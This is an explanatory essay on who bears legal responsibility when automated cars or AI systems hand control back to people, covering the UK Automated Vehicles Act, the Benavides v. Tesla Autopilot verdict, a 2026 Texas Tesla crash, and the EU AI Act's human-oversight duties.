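Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives while the system is engaged. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the authorities pursue the company. The user must still be sober and have insurance and a driving licence.

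If the car needs the user to take over, it issues a transition demand. It must then keep driving safely and legally for a set period that is long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The user's duties return when they take control or when the period ends, whichever comes first. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

| Rule | Who has the driving or flying duty while automation works | Effect of a withdrawal on that duty | Time the rule allows for taking over |
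|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot-in-command rule | The pilot | None | No minimum |
| Vienna Convention, driver assistance | The driver | None | No minimum |
| Vienna Convention, automated driving | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The company | Returns to the user after a transition demand | The transition period |

The UK Act handles silent failures best. If the car reaches a limit without detecting it and never issues a demand to take over, the user had no warning and keeps the protection. Under the rules for driver assistance, the same person would be responsible because they should have been watching. The Act is less convincing about the first seconds after a takeover. The full legal duty returns at once, but takeover experiments suggest that the driver's ability may take many seconds longer to recover. A court could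 allow for this when it decides what a careful driver would have done in the circumstances.

Drivers can't yet rely on this protection. In 2025 the UK government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, and the protection will apply only to cars authorised under the Act. Until then, a person in the driving seat of a car on sale in Britain has the ordinary duties of a driver, however much of the steering the car does.

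### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road while it is on. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S on a dark two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what happened next and which facts the two sides disputed.

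Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph while the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, it displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign, and a Chevrolet Tahoe was parked beyond the junction with two people beside it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert. It hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

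McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that gave him 11 seconds to stop, and his brakes worked. He lacked the information he needed only because he was looking at the floor. Autopilot aborted with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was some 46 metres from the Tahoe. Even hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would have needed about 55 metres to stop the car, so the alert came too late to work as a handover.

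The case against Tesla rested on what happened before those 11 seconds. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He had often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. He had received one strikeout earlier on the day of the crash. Tesla's manual said the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on the road where he crashed. McGee knew that watching for stop signs was his job, but he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

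The plaintiffs said the design was defective because the software did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads, no camera checked the driver's attention, and the car did not brake for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists these claims in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) and replies that none of the three missing features was standard in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused more false braking. The objection about false braking is reasonable, but it applies only to the third feature.

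On 1 August 2025 the jury found both McGee and Tesla at fault. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the amounts, from which the payments follow:

| | Amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 67% McGee, 33% Tesla | |
| Damages to Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Damages to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
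| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

The percentages divide fault, not how much each party caused the crash. If McGee had looked up in time, nobody would have been hurt, and the same may be true if the car had braked. Two causes can each be necessary, so it makes little sense to split causation into shares that add up to 100%. Tesla's total is far more than a third of the damages because the punitive award applies only to Tesla. To make that award, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

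In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages a defendant owes, which would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, which seriously weakens the case on causation. But a driver without automated steering has a strong reason not to search the floor for long, and Tesla had a record of how McGee behaved when the car steered for him.

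The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The award is not final, since Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

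In this case the jury did not put all the blame on the nearest human, although he had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) takes the verdict as a warning to Tesla that blaming the driver may not persuade juries. One verdict is weak evidence of a trend, though. Many similar cases had been dismissed or settled before trial, and Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle this one for $60 million.

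Manufacturers will find it harder to call misuse by inattentive drivers unforeseeable. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a member of Congress has since cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Tesla has said its systems require fully attentive drivers.

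### The crash in Katy, Texas

Another driver overrode a Tesla's speed with the accelerator on 19 June 2026, but the outcome on fault was very different. The Model 3 drove straight through a junction where the road ended in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

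NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms from the car's records that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is also driver assistance despite its name. But he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. His statement was true but left out the most important fact, that he had overridden the system.

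| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Pressed by no more than 20% | Pressed fully |
| Speed | 62 mph, with Autopilot's limit at 45 mph | More than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone |
| Automation before impact | Kept steering, then aborted about 1.65 seconds before | Engaged, but overridden by the driver |
| Outcome so far | Jury divided the fault; appeal pending | Investigation continuing |

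Without such records, investigators would have had to choose between the driver's word and the manufacturer's. Witnesses and cameras can show how fast a car was going but not whether the driver or the computer made it accelerate. In 2023, a federal court relied on similar evidence when it rejected a family's claim that their Tesla had accelerated by itself into a restaurant. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Sheds Suit Blaming Car’s Crash on Spontaneous Acceleration* (2023) reports that the evidence indicated the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

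A record of the pedal does not show why the driver pressed it. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out. An unconscious person's foot could conceivably hold a pedal down, so the pedal data alone cannot disprove this. If he was unconscious, he caused the crash without being able to act, and blame would depend on whether he had any warning that he was unfit to drive. Notebookcheck reports that he faces a manslaughter charge. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, although some headlines said it had found the driver at fault.

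The manufacturer usually holds the data, which gives it an advantage in a dispute. In the Benavides case, Tesla produced some of the crash data late, which it said was a mistake, and the judge found no bad faith. It would be better to specify in advance what the car must record and who may read it. UN Regulation 157, for example, requires automated cars to record when the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand or detects an override by the driver. Such a record can establish who had control at each moment. To find out whether the person could have used that control, investigators also need to know what the car displayed and how long the person had to respond.

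### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties before anything goes wrong. Article 14 applies to the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or market them under their own name. They must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it is malfunctioning;
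- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

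These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The annex includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so the duties will apply in many control rooms. They will not apply directly to aircraft, cars or ships' equipment, which have their own EU safety laws, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

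The two articles cover much of what an overseer needs, but an organisation can formally comply with them and still have nobody who can take over. Suppose an AI system runs the pumps of a city's water network. The utility has given a trained operator a stop button and full authority to override the system. Two sensors then give conflicting readings, and the system stops by itself. The operator has not set the pumps by hand for three years. The display shows the current pressures but not the plan the system was following, and a main will burst in four minutes unless someone lowers the pressure.

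This operator has authority and is competent in the sense of holding a certificate. The stop button doesn't help because the system has already stopped, and a water network without control may not stay safe for long. The duties in Article 26 don't address time. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because a general warning to check the aid did little to help the students in the space-capsule experiments.

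The utility could test whether its operators can take over by withdrawing the system in a simulator without notice, including on night shifts. It would measure how long each operator took to find the problem and bring the pressure under control, and compare this with the four minutes available. The test would need many trials, because even if 20 out of 20 operators succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If most operators needed six minutes, the utility would know before an accident that it had given them a duty they could not fulfil, and it would have to change the display, the staffing or the automation.
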